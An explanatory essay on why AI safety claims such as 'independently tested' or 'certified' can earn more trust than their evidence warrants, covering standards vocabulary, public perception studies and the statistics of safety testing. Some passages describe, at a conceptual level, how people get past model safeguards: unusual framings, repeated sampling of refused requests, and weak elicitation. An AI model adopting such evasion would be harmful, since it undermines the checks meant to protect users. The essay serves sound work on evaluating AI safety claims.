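# How official-sounding AI safety claims can earn more trust than their testing supports

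## Why non-specialists judge AI safety claims by their wording

An AI safety claim is a public statement that an AI system, or the company behind it, meets some standard of safety. Developers make these claims in launch announcements, sales material and system cards, which are their reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Each claim should rest on a check, meaning a test, review or inspection. Most people who read the claim never see the check and could not assess it if they did. These non-specialists, who include many journalists, corporate buyers and legislators, have to judge the claim by its wording, for instance "the model was independently tested for safety".

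That sentence would be true of either of two hypothetical engagements. In the first, a developer hires a consultancy for four days. Two testers use the same chat window as the public and test for one risk, that the model will help someone make a chemical weapon. They enter about 300 requests, get nothing useful, and write a short report. In the second, a team spends six months with full access. They test the model with and without its safeguards, read the developer's internal test records, interview staff, cover several risks, and repeat their tests after the developer fixes the faults they found.

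A developer could truthfully publish the same seven words after either engagement. Readers can't tell which one took place. The sentence is passive, so it can leave out who did the testing, and it also leaves out the result.

Specialists care how thorough an outside check is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access, both to a model and to the organisation behind it, allows more outside scrutiny, and adds that the secure access companies provide lags behind what is possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts audits into assurance levels, which grade how much confidence a check can support, but a system could accurately be called "audited" at any of them. At one of the lower levels, auditors can catch sloppy safety practice and cherry-picked test results, but they would miss undisclosed training runs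 and problems in systems they did not sample. Even at the third level, "high assurance", they have to assume that the monitoring works as intended.

Developers make most safety claims, and they test their own models before release. Outside checks come from private evaluators, ranging from consultancies to nonprofits such as METR, and from government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for "Independent Verification Organizations" to assess AI systems against objectives the state defines (*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, 2026). *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, argues that companies should have to show that their systems perform as claimed. For now, companies also control much of the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*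 (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model uninvited risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Informal trust is the confidence a person forms from wording, reputation and the names of institutions, without examining the evidence. Warranted confidence is the degree of belief that the underlying check supports. The four-day test warrants some confidence about one risk and none about others, such as whether the model would help with a cyberattack. The six-month examination warrants much more. Informal trust could easily be the same in both cases because the wording is the same.

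In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Other people give or withhold trust, so nobody can obtain it directly. Trustworthiness belongs to the person or institution asking for trust, and depends on honesty, competence and reliability. Trust is easy to measure. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in the UK, 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Polls can't in the same way establish who deserves trust, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy.

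O'Neill also objects that such polls record attitudes to types of people, such as doctors or bank managers, while a patient needs to judge one particular doctor. The same problem applies to safety claims. A reader who is reassured to learn that "a government institute" tested a model is relying on an attitude to a type of institution, when they need to judge the particular test.

Misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust are both common and harmful. O'Neill's example of the first is the supposedly shrewd professionals who gave their money to Bernard Madoff. Her example of the second is the parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles. The AI equivalents would be a bank that deploys a model because of the four-day test, and a hospital that rejects the model scrutinized for six months because every vendor makes the same claim. The hospital's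 mistake is less likely to make the news. O'Neill observes that commentators seldom report trustworthy performance, since they consider it normal.

### Relying on experts whose reasons one cannot assess

Telling people to look at the evidence for themselves does not get them far. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can rationally believe it if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if the layperson has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence, and perhaps cannot understand it. His main argument is that the alternative is absurd. In any complex society, people collectively know far more than one person could check, so if the layperson's belief is irrational, nearly everyone's beliefs are. Someone who insisted on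 working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable opinions than someone who deferred.

B may rely on A's evidence for the claim p, but B's reasons for relying on A add nothing to the case for p itself. A chain of people relying on other people must also end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig's formula also assumes that p stays the same from one end of the chain to the other, and with safety claims it often does not. The two testers have good reason to believe that about 300 requests through a chat window yielded no useful help with chemical weapons, but the reader of the seven words comes to believe that the model is safe. The reader may be entirely rational in deferring to the testers and still have no grounds for that belief, because the testers had none either.

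Hardwig allows the layman to refuse deference to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is acting in bad faith, or is covering for colleagues. He points out that these objections matter more to a layman than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself and will detect a colleague's bias. This partly explains why "independently" makes the seven-word sentence so much more convincing, since it answers the one kind of objection that a non-specialist is equipped to raise.

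Evaluators are often non-specialists too. Hardwig gives the example of a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how others had obtained a given number in it. Similarly, an AI evaluator who tests a model through the public interface takes the developer's word that the same model will go on sale.

Non-specialists have a harder time when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Hardwig goes too far in calling a layperson's reliance on experts "blind", but he still sees a problem for a novice who hears two people who both claim expertise contradict each other. A scientist can gauge a colleague's authority by comparing the colleague's views with her own, but the novice has no opinion on the subject that he trusts enough to use this way. Goldman likens him to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can at least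 find out who was at the scene and whose eyesight is good. Goldman asks whether a novice can do something similar with intellectual experts, and examines five kinds of evidence that might help. He also distinguishes experts from reputational experts, people who are widely believed to be experts. A well-known institutional name conveys that reputation rather than the expertise itself.

Suppose that the day after the developer publishes its sentence, a security researcher announces that she used prompts to bypass the model's safeguards in an afternoon. The two claims may not conflict, even though a non-specialist now seems to face Goldman's choice. She may have got the model to write scam emails, while the consultancy asked only about chemical weapons. To tell, the reader would need to know the scope of each check, meaning which model version, risks, safeguards and conditions of use it covered,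 and neither announcement includes that information.

### Safety as a credence good

With most products, buyers who cannot judge an expert's opinion can rely on their own experience instead. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Clothes are search goods, because buyers can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because buyers learn its quality by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them.

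*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates two uses of the term "credence good". In the first, buyers don't know what they need but can tell whether the problem has gone away, as with a car repair. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods, which tastes like any other tuna.

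People mostly can't judge an AI model's safety by using it. Someone who uses a model every day for a year will learn whether it writes decent code, but not whether it would help a poisoner, because she never asks it to. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation in ten million. Nearly all of its users will have the same experience as users of a model that never does. Delayed harms are also hard to notice. A security hole in code that a model wrote may go undetected until somebody exploits it years later. Some failures do show up in ordinary use. If a customer service bot insults customers, its owner will hear about it quickly.

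*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) also classifies an AI system's safety against rare or diverse threats as a credence attribute, which outsiders can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost. It classifies the extent of a developer's testing as a Potemkin attribute, which outsiders cannot detect without inside information. So when a company says its system is "safe" because it was "independently tested", readers are even less able to check the testing than the safety.

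*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares buyers of AI with airline passengers, who cannot evaluate aviation software. Learning about safety from failures after release is a poor substitute for evaluation because, the paper warns, it leaves the public exposed to those failures in the meantime.

Some evidence from older markets suggests that buyers' ignorance matters. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in other ways, so this is suggestive at best. Reputation, which informal trust relies on heavily, may not help much. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that letting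 some buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before did little for efficiency, while requiring sellers to supply adequate quality improved it a lot. Those buyers found out whether their problem was solved, but most users of an AI system will never learn that much about its safety.

### From the check to the listener's belief

The description of a test is usually rewritten several times between the people who did the testing and the person who hears about it. The description of the four-day test might change as follows.

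| Step | What it consists of | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying check | Two testers, four days, one risk, the public chat window | |
| Technical report | "Over four days we sent about 300 requests in English to the March version through the public interface. We obtained no materially useful help with chemical weapons. We did not examine other risks. A more skilled or patient attacker might succeed." | The testers' own sense of how hard they pushed, and the ideas they had no time to try |
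| Summary in the system card | "External experts obtained no materially useful help with chemical weapons." | The four days, the interface, the language, the version, the warning about better attackers |
| Press line | "The model was independently tested for safety." | The risk and the result |
| Listener's belief | "Outside experts checked this model and found it safe." | Nothing; the listener has supplied a new result and a much wider scope |

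Every sentence down to the press line is true. If the listener's belief is false, the error enters at the last step, which nobody at the company wrote. It is therefore hard to hold anyone responsible, and a fact-checker who went through the announcement line by line would find nothing to correct.

Writers sometimes omit qualifications out of self-interest. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental study of AI markets, describes sellers' ordinary incentives to disclose selectively and to delay or bury unfavourable information, and notes that AI suppliers can highlight flattering benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. But a scrupulous writer with room for only one line would lose most of the same qualifications. O'Neill makes this point about school league tables, which are much easier to read than the records behind them because they assume, for example, that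 an exam pass in one subject is worth the same as a pass in any other. Readers often have only the simplified version. Goldman remarks that a novice may know an expert's case only from a second-hand press account that leaves out the details.

The press line also leaves out which version was tested, and this omission matters more with time. The testers examined the March version. If the developer releases an update in May, the press line will still be circulating, and few readers will think to ask which version it refers to. NTIA also cites a comment that audits before deployment are not sufficient, because they may not capture how a system behaves once people use it in particular contexts.

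Most of the missing details are also ones a non-specialist could have used. Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, whose truth the novice cannot judge, and exoteric ones, which lie outside the specialism and may be possible for the novice to check. Whether a model's answer amounts to "materially useful help" with a chemical weapon is esoteric. Anybody can understand that the work took four days, that it covered one risk and that the testers had no more access than a member of the public, and a journalist could confirm these details with a phone call. The system card reports the esoteric finding but omits nearly all of these details.

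The description of the six-month examination is rewritten in the same steps and ends up as the same seven words. This time the rewriting leaves out the full access, the tests without safeguards and the second round after the fixes, which were all reasons for more confidence. A reader who has learned to discount "independently tested" will discount it here too and believe less than the evidence supports.

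## What "tested", "audited", "verified" and "certified" mean, and what the public hears

Several of the words in AI safety claims have official definitions. Most of these come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for professional testers and certifiers published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A press office can ignore the definitions, and few of its readers will have heard of them. But the definitions show the minimum that must be true before a specialist would accept each word.

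These terms depend on the idea of a "specified requirement", a need or expectation that somebody has stated. The requirement can be detailed, such as "The model gives no materially useful help with chemical weapons to a user of the public chat window", or very general, such as "The company manages AI risks responsibly". A product can conform to either kind, so a specialist who hears that it conforms will ask which requirement it meets.

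### The technical meanings

ISO/IEC defines "testing" as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. One characteristic is enough, and the object does not have to pass. Even if the two testers in the four-day engagement had got weapon instructions out of the model, the developer could still have called it "tested".

AI developers talk more often about "evaluations" and "red teaming", neither of which is among the examination methods ISO/IEC defines. An evaluation usually means giving a model a set of tasks and scoring its answers. Red teaming means trying to make the model misbehave, as the two testers did with their 300 requests. A fixed set of tasks is easy to repeat on the next version, but it covers only what its designers thought of. Red teamers can follow up a suspicious answer, though two teams with the same model may report quite different findings.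 A developer can say a model was evaluated or red-teamed even if it did badly.

An "audit" has more structure. The auditor collects information and objectively evaluates how far something meets requirements set beforehand. An outsider who reads a developer's documents and writes up their impressions has not done an audit in this sense. Audits can cover management systems and processes as well as products, so a company that announces one may mean that auditors reviewed its staff training procedures, and they may have found many problems.

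ISO/IEC distinguishes "verification" from "validation", though the words sound interchangeable. Verification confirms that something is true, and it suits claims about past events or results already obtained. For example, a verifier could confirm from the logs that the testers sent 300 requests to the March version. Validation confirms that something is plausible for a specific intended use, and it suits claims about the future. A validator could consider whether the evidence makes it plausible that the model will be suitable as a homework helper next year. Plausibility is a lower standard than truth, but a necessary one because next year's evidence doesn't exist yet. Neither definition requires the person doing the confirming to be independent of the company.

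"Formal verification" is a computer science term for a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely written specification. "Formal" refers to formal logic, not official status. Where such a proof is possible, it can be better than any amount of testing, because it covers every case within the specification, including those no tester would think to try. Writing the specification is the difficulty for AI models, because nobody has a mathematical definition of requirements such as "gives no useful help to a poisoner". Fresz, who summarises earlier studies of how practitioners see AI certification, concludes that formal verification can help make AI systems safe but does not solve the problem of certifying them.

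Testing, auditing and verification are ways of finding something out, and certification is a statement that may follow. ISO/IEC defines "attestation" as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that an object meets specified requirements. This is called a "declaration" when a company makes the statement about its own product, and "certification" only when a third party makes it, so a company that says it has "self-certified" its model is contradicting itself in this vocabulary. Hiring an outside consultant doesn't necessarily make the statement a certification, because ISO/IEC counts work by a consultant under the company's control as the company's own.

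Unlike "tested" or "audited", "certified" includes the result, which is that somebody decided the object met the requirements. A reader still has to find out what those requirements were. The certification also has a scope, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC adds that the assurance it provides is not by itself a legal guarantee.

"Accreditation" is a third party's statement that a testing or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent at particular tasks. A laboratory could be accredited to test AI models, but a model could not be accredited, because it does not test or certify anything.

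### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

The easiest AI company certificate to misunderstand is the one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. ISO describes the standard as a way to set up policies and procedures for governing AI across an organisation, rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications. It uses a method called Plan-Do-Check-Act, in which a company decides how to handle AI risks, follows that plan, checks whether it worked and corrects what did not. The certifier examines whether the company has such a system and runs it as the standard requires. In principle, the certifier could do all of this without entering a prompt into the company's model.

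A single department of a larger organisation can seek its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. Even a new business that is not yet fully operational may qualify if it can show evidence of suitable procedures, policies and governance structures. The consortium also notes that no widely adopted standard fully addresses whether a model performs consistently after its developer retrains it, so a certificate for the management system gives a buyer little assurance about a recent update.

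Suppose a software vendor with 3,000 staff obtains a certificate for its 40-person legal research department, then advertises "ISO-certified AI" on its homepage. ISO did not certify anything, because it leaves certification to outside bodies. The certificate also covers only the department's procedures, not the AI itself. If the vendor's best-selling product is a coding assistant that another department built, the certificate has no connection with what most customers are buying.

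Amtivo, a certification company, tells its clients not to use a management system certificate to endorse a product, and to make clear which parts of the business the certificate covers. These rules apply only to Amtivo's clients. ISO wants people to send complaints about misleading claims to the certification body that issued the certificate, so a suspicious customer first has to find out which body that was.

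In July 2025, ISO published additional requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meant to ensure that auditors have specialised knowledge of AI (ISO, 2025). IEC (2025) classes this certification as a third-party activity. Schemes for certifying AI products come under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, so a management system certificate does not certify a vendor's products.

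The certificate still has some value. The AIQI Consortium warns that companies without earlier certificates for quality or information security management may lack regular review cycles, formal risk management and the involvement of senior leaders. A company that has these things seems more likely to notice a fault and to have somebody whose job is to fix it. Fresz also reports that a common theme in the studies of practitioners is that AI certification will rely mainly on analysing the processes used to create AI systems. Nobody can try every input to a large model, so evidence about how a company works may be some of the better evidence available. But a careful company can still release a model with a fault it missed.

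The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, involves even less outside checking. It is voluntary guidance with no pass mark, and NIST does not certify companies against it. A company could write that its practices "align with the NIST framework" after a year of serious internal work or after a single afternoon's review. Some readers will mistake the company's description of itself for a government agency's finding.

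### How the public understands the terms

In 2023 and 2024 the British government was promoting "AI assurance", its umbrella term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. Organisations were using the related terms inconsistently, so the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit commissioned Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study of how the public understood them.

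The researchers recruited 35 people whose confidence in technology varied. Each joined two 90-minute online focus groups, a week apart. The first round covered trust in general and introduced the terms. In the second, participants discussed the terms in relation to four uses of AI: driverless cars, lesson planning, personalised healthcare and unlocking a phone by facial recognition. The researchers rated most of the terms high, medium or low for how much they reassured people.

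Nobody in the groups had heard of "AI assurance". They worked out what it might involve by comparing it to things they knew, such as car safety tests, school inspections and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. They found "safety testing", "validation", "risk assessment" and "legally compliant" highly reassuring. "Audit", "performance testing" and "impact assessment" were moderately reassuring, while "formal verification", "bias audit", "compliance audit" and "conformity assessment" gave little reassurance.

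The table compares the technical meanings with the readings that Thinks Insight & Strategy recorded.

| Term | Technical meaning | How participants read it | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Determining one or more safety characteristics by a set procedure; the object may fail | Practical protection, like seat belts and airbags | High |
| Validation | Confirming that something is plausible for a specific intended use | A formal, independent check that would catch serious risks | High |
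| Audit | Examining evidence to see how far an object meets requirements set beforehand | Thorough checks that happen regularly | Medium |
| Formal verification | Mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification | Jargon, though "formal" suggested an official process | Low |
| Conformity assessment | Demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements | Jargon, and unclear what the AI has to conform to | Low |
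| Trusted third party | ISO/IEC defines only "third-party": independent of the provider, with no user interest in the object | Possibly an independent body, possibly a business | Low |
| Certified | A third party has stated that the object meets specified requirements | An official body has checked and approved it | No grade; understanding high |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial | Much the same as "certified", or too vague to define | No grade; understanding medium |

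Participants' readings of "validation" were the furthest from the definition. They took the word to mean an independent process that would catch serious risks, but ISO/IEC's definition doesn't require independence and requires only plausibility. The researchers partly caused this by supplying an explanation with the term that said the check was independent. The high grade may therefore reflect the explanation as much as the word, and a company that printed "validated" without an explanation might get a lower one.

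People assumed that an "audit" meant regular checks. ISO/IEC uses a different word, "surveillance", for repeating checks to keep a statement of conformity valid. A single audit of a system's March version still counts as an audit, so "audited" doesn't imply that the auditors came back in June.

Participants felt surest about the term "certified", and they were right that it involves a check against criteria. Their idea that an "official body" does the checking is more doubtful. Certification bodies include companies such as Amtivo, and ISO/IEC says that the owner of a certification scheme, who is responsible for its rules, can be a trade association or the certifier itself. One man in the groups, supposedly among the less confident users of technology, took "certification scheme" to mean "a group that would certify themselves together", which raises a real question about who writes the rules.

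Most participants only needed to know that an AI product was certified. They compared certification to the FCA's mark on financial products and the British Lion mark on eggs. They weren't sure how the FCA evaluates firms, but this didn't bother them much. They cared much more about who did the certifying, and wanted a body with expertise in AI and no profit to make from it.

Participants approached other technology similarly, relying on brand names, what their friends used and whether a website looked well made. They also took a web browser's padlock symbol to mean that somebody had checked the site and found it safe. The padlock indicates an encrypted connection, which a fraudulent site can also have.

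The low grades suggest that sounding official isn't enough to win people over. Participants found "conformity assessment" opaque and asked what the AI was supposed to conform to, since they doubted there were any rules yet. A specialist would ask the same question. Formal verification is potentially the strongest method in the table, but its name put people off. One man complained, "They're saying something but it means nothing". "Legally compliant" did well because it sounded official and people could understand it.

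People were often sensibly sceptical. They suspected that companies did "performance testing" to improve their products for their own benefit, and pointed out that better performance does not necessarily make an AI system safer. One participant called "trusted third party" "a bit wishy-washy". The groups could not tell whether it meant an independent body or a business, and in practice a trusted third party can be both.

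The AI's purpose also mattered, often more than the wording. Many of the less digitally confident participants would not trust a driverless car even if it had a certificate, and many people wanted to see others using such cars first. But they were comfortable with facial recognition on a phone without hearing about any checks, because they assumed a well-known brand would have done them.

### Companies, products and misplaced suspicion

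Thinks Insight & Strategy also asked about three kinds of certification. Most people found "a certified product" the clearest. "An AI product developed by a certified AI professional" was less clear, and mainly reassured people who knew about chartered engineers or similar professionals. The groups liked "an AI product developed by a certified AI company" least, because they assumed the developers would do the checking themselves and put profit before safety.

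A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is closest to the option that participants in the Thinks Insight & Strategy research liked least. Their assumption about that option would be wrong here, because IEC classes the certification as a third-party activity. A vendor that accurately describes its certificate as covering the company's management of AI may therefore meet undeserved suspicion, while one that lets customers think the product itself is certified can expect a better reception than it deserves. Thinks Insight & Strategy did not test reactions to real 42001 claims, but if the reactions it found carry over, vendors have a commercial reason to be vague about what their certificates cover.

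The practitioners in Fresz's summary expect certification to mainly examine how a system is developed, while the people in the focus groups most easily understood a certificate for the finished product. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues studied trust seals for AI systems and found that participants most wanted verification but understood verification seals the least. People can apparently want a check strongly without being able to tell which label would show that it was done.

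### How far to rely on the focus groups

The Thinks study shows that people make these misreadings, but not how common they are. It had only 35 participants, and they talked in groups, where one confident speaker can influence the others. The study reports grades without counts, so a "medium" might mean that everyone was lukewarm or that the groups disagreed.

Comparisons between terms are even less reliable, because the researchers used different terms for different uses of AI. They discussed safety terms for driverless cars and terms such as "bias audit" for lesson planning, where participants kept returning to whether AI belonged in education at all. Most participants also did not see bias as a major risk of AI. The low grade for "bias audit" may reflect those views more than the word "audit" itself, which got a medium grade on its own. A survey that randomly assigned different words to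 the same product would better separate these effects.

The setting may also have made participants more demanding than usual. Thinks Insight & Strategy notes that they asked for more detail after long discussion, and that none of them had needed it before using products like Alexa. Customers who glance at a product page will probably ask fewer questions about "validation" than people who have just spent three hours discussing it in focus groups.

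The researchers concluded that communication should promote the "who" rather than the "what". People did want to know who had done the checking, and they can look that up. But the government unit had asked how to enable *justified* public trust, and the advice serves that aim badly if communication leaves out the "what". A famous institute's name on the four-day test would have raised readers' confidence without making the test any broader.

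### The audit expectation gap

Accountants have had a version of this problem for at least half a century. Auditors who find nothing seriously wrong in a company's accounts issue an unqualified, or "clean", opinion. They state that the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects, which leaves room for small errors. They offer "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence but not certainty. They do not check every transaction, and they may miss fraud when managers collude to forge documents. A company can also go bankrupt even if its accounts are entirely accurate.

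Much of the public reads a clean audit opinion as a guarantee against fraud or failure, so when a company collapses soon after receiving one, people ask what the auditors were doing. Carl Liggio (1974) called this the "expectation gap", the difference between what auditors expect of themselves and what users of accounts expect of them.

Brenda Porter (1993) divided the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks they deliver into three parts, by cause. The first is unreasonable expectations, which no auditor could meet at a sensible cost. The second is reasonable expectations that professional standards don't require auditors to meet. The third is duties that the standards do require but that the public thinks auditors perform poorly.

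Porter's division is useful for AI because it separates problems that need different remedies. A reader who takes "tested for safety" to mean that a model will never cause harm expects something no tester could supply, and better public information might help. A reader who expects the developer to state which version the testers examined is asking for one line of text. If no rule requires that line, the rules need changing, and explaining to the public what testing means will not help. If the testers promised 300 requests and sent 30, they did the job badly. A profession under criticism has an interest in blaming complaints on unreasonable expectations, and AI developers and evaluators will have the same interest.

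Financial auditors work to common standards and issue their opinions in largely standard wording, so an investor who learns what a clean opinion means can apply that knowledge to other companies. Auditors of AI systems may use different requirements from one another, so someone who learns what "audited" meant in one developer's announcement may have to check again for the next.

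## What a passed safety test shows

When a model passes a safety test, either it doesn't have the flaw the testers were looking for or the test missed it. How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how likely the flaw was before the test and on the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a flaw that is present.

### From a pass to a probability

Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model has a serious flaw, and let s be the sensitivity. Suppose for now that the test never raises a false alarm, so a sound model always passes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a model which passed is flawed anyway:

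P(flaw | pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

A developer can publish the same statement that its model passed a safety test whether the test catches most flawed models or only some of them. If 20 of 100 models are flawed, a test with a sensitivity of 40% catches 8 of them and passes the other 12, along with all 80 sound models. Of the 92 models that pass, 12 are flawed, or 13%. A test with a sensitivity of 95% catches 19 of the flawed models and passes one, so only one of the 81 passing models is flawed, or 1.2%.

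The starting probability matters as much as the test does.

| Chance of a serious flaw before the test | After a pass at 40% sensitivity | After a pass at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 13% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 47% | 7% |

A weak test of a model that was probably safe can leave the same 1.2% chance that the model is unsafe as a strong test of a riskier one. Two people who start with different estimates of a model's risk can reasonably disagree after it passes the same test. The calculation also assumes that the developer would have published a failure.

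Real tests raise false alarms, for instance when an automated judge marks a harmless answer as dangerous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a version of the formula that allows for this. A pass multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − s)/(1 − a), where s is the share of dangerous models that the test flags and a is the share of acceptable models that it wrongly flags. If a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a pass lowers a 20% chance of a flaw to 2.7%. If it instead flags 85% of acceptable models, a pass lowers the chance only to 14%, because the test flags most models whether or not they are dangerous. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, but they show why a red team's high success rate at breaking models is a poor guide to how reassuring it is when the team fails to break one.

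Testers can estimate s with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If their test catches 19 of 20 such models, their best estimate of s is 95%, though with only 20 models the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build these reference models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. Without that number, outsiders can't judge how much evidence a pass provides.

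### The rule of three

For a simple test that sends a model a list of prompts, sensitivity depends on how often the flaw appears and how many prompts the testers send. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520. Kaur calculates that a model which gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of giving none in 520, so the test's sensitivity to that flaw is about 40%. Raising it to 95% would take about 3,000 prompts. The two tests in the worked example could therefore differ only in length, with one nearly six times as long as the other.

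Testers can also work backward from a clean result to an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails at rate f, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is roughly 3/n. So if testers see no failures in n independent trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After a thousand clean trials, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. At a rate of 0.3%, that would be 3,000 failures in a million similar requests.

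Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. These questions apply to AI with little change.

The true failure rate may be far below this upper bound, or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of side effects that nobody observed. A critic who reads "up to 3,000 failures" as "3,000 failures expected" makes the opposite mistake from a reader who takes a clean result to mean there are no failures.

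The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Test designers tend to write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. With families of 25 prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, a thousand prompts without a failure would count as about 294 independent ones under Kaur's approximation, and the ceiling on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 1%.

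Kaur counts a hundred requests from an expert as one trial if each request is shaped by the answer to the last. If the two testers in the four-day engagement worked this way, their 300 requests don't justify a ceiling of 1%. Their work can still be useful, because a skilled attempt to break a model can be far more sensitive than a list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a single well-aimed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list. A campaign's value depends on how well it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones, which the number of requests doesn't measure.

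### When users search for weaknesses

The rule of three applies only to requests that resemble the ones in the test, and attackers look for requests that don't. Suppose a model refuses every plain request for a poison recipe but answers requests written as chess commentary, which make up one in ten million of all requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss the weakness. The 0.3% ceiling would be correct for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who discovered the trick would succeed every time and could post it online.

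Kaur argues more generally that a clean test places no upper limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption that links test requests to real ones. Prompts in two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, were over three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users. The benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers type, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

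Ordinary users also vary more than test designers expect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) collected the questions people ask to find out whether they are talking to an AI, and found them far more diverse than machine-written versions. It concluded that tests built on machine-written questions probably misrepresent how models behave in real use.

Attackers can also repeat a request that was refused. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that is usually refused may occasionally get an answer. If a request works 1% of the time, somebody who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that many requests have small success rates like this, and that much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest rates. Evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands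 of requests, while models in use handle billions a day, so the worst requests may well turn up only after release.

### What a test can miss

A test is less sensitive if testers can't draw out what the model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. If a tester asks for weapon instructions in a chat window and the model refuses, the tester learns something about its safeguards but little about what it knows. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to both the final model and a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the software that runs the model as a coding agent. Testers with only a few days have less chance to use such resources. Anthropic warns that when its own searches for bad behaviour find fewer failures in one model than in another, this may be partly because the searchers didn't find the set-up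 most likely to provoke that behaviour.

Changes made to a model after testing can make even a very sensitive test much less informative about the released version. Suppose half of all serious flaws in released models come from such changes. A test that catches 95% of the flaws in the version it examined then catches only 47.5% of those in the released version. With p at 20%, a pass leaves an 11.6% chance of a serious flaw in the released model, almost as high as after the weak test. This would be true even if the testers made no mistakes and reported accurately on the version they had.

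Tests may also fail to measure what their names suggest. Kaur describes SafetyBench as a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a model can pick the safe answer on such a test without acting safely. The 250 safe prompts in another suite, XSTest, check whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused nothing would get a perfect score on them.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of weakness across the field in *Measuring what Matters*. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a language model benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring method. Twenty-nine experts then examined what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment often had this problem,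 since researchers don't agree on what a word like "harmlessness" means. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

The review gives good reason to check what a test measures rather than rely on its title, but its figures don't translate directly into a failure rate for safety tests. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review left out tests that companies released without peer review, which may include many of the ones in system cards. The coding also depended heavily on judgement, and two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately well. A contested definition also doesn't invalidate a benchmark if its designers state which definition they chose.

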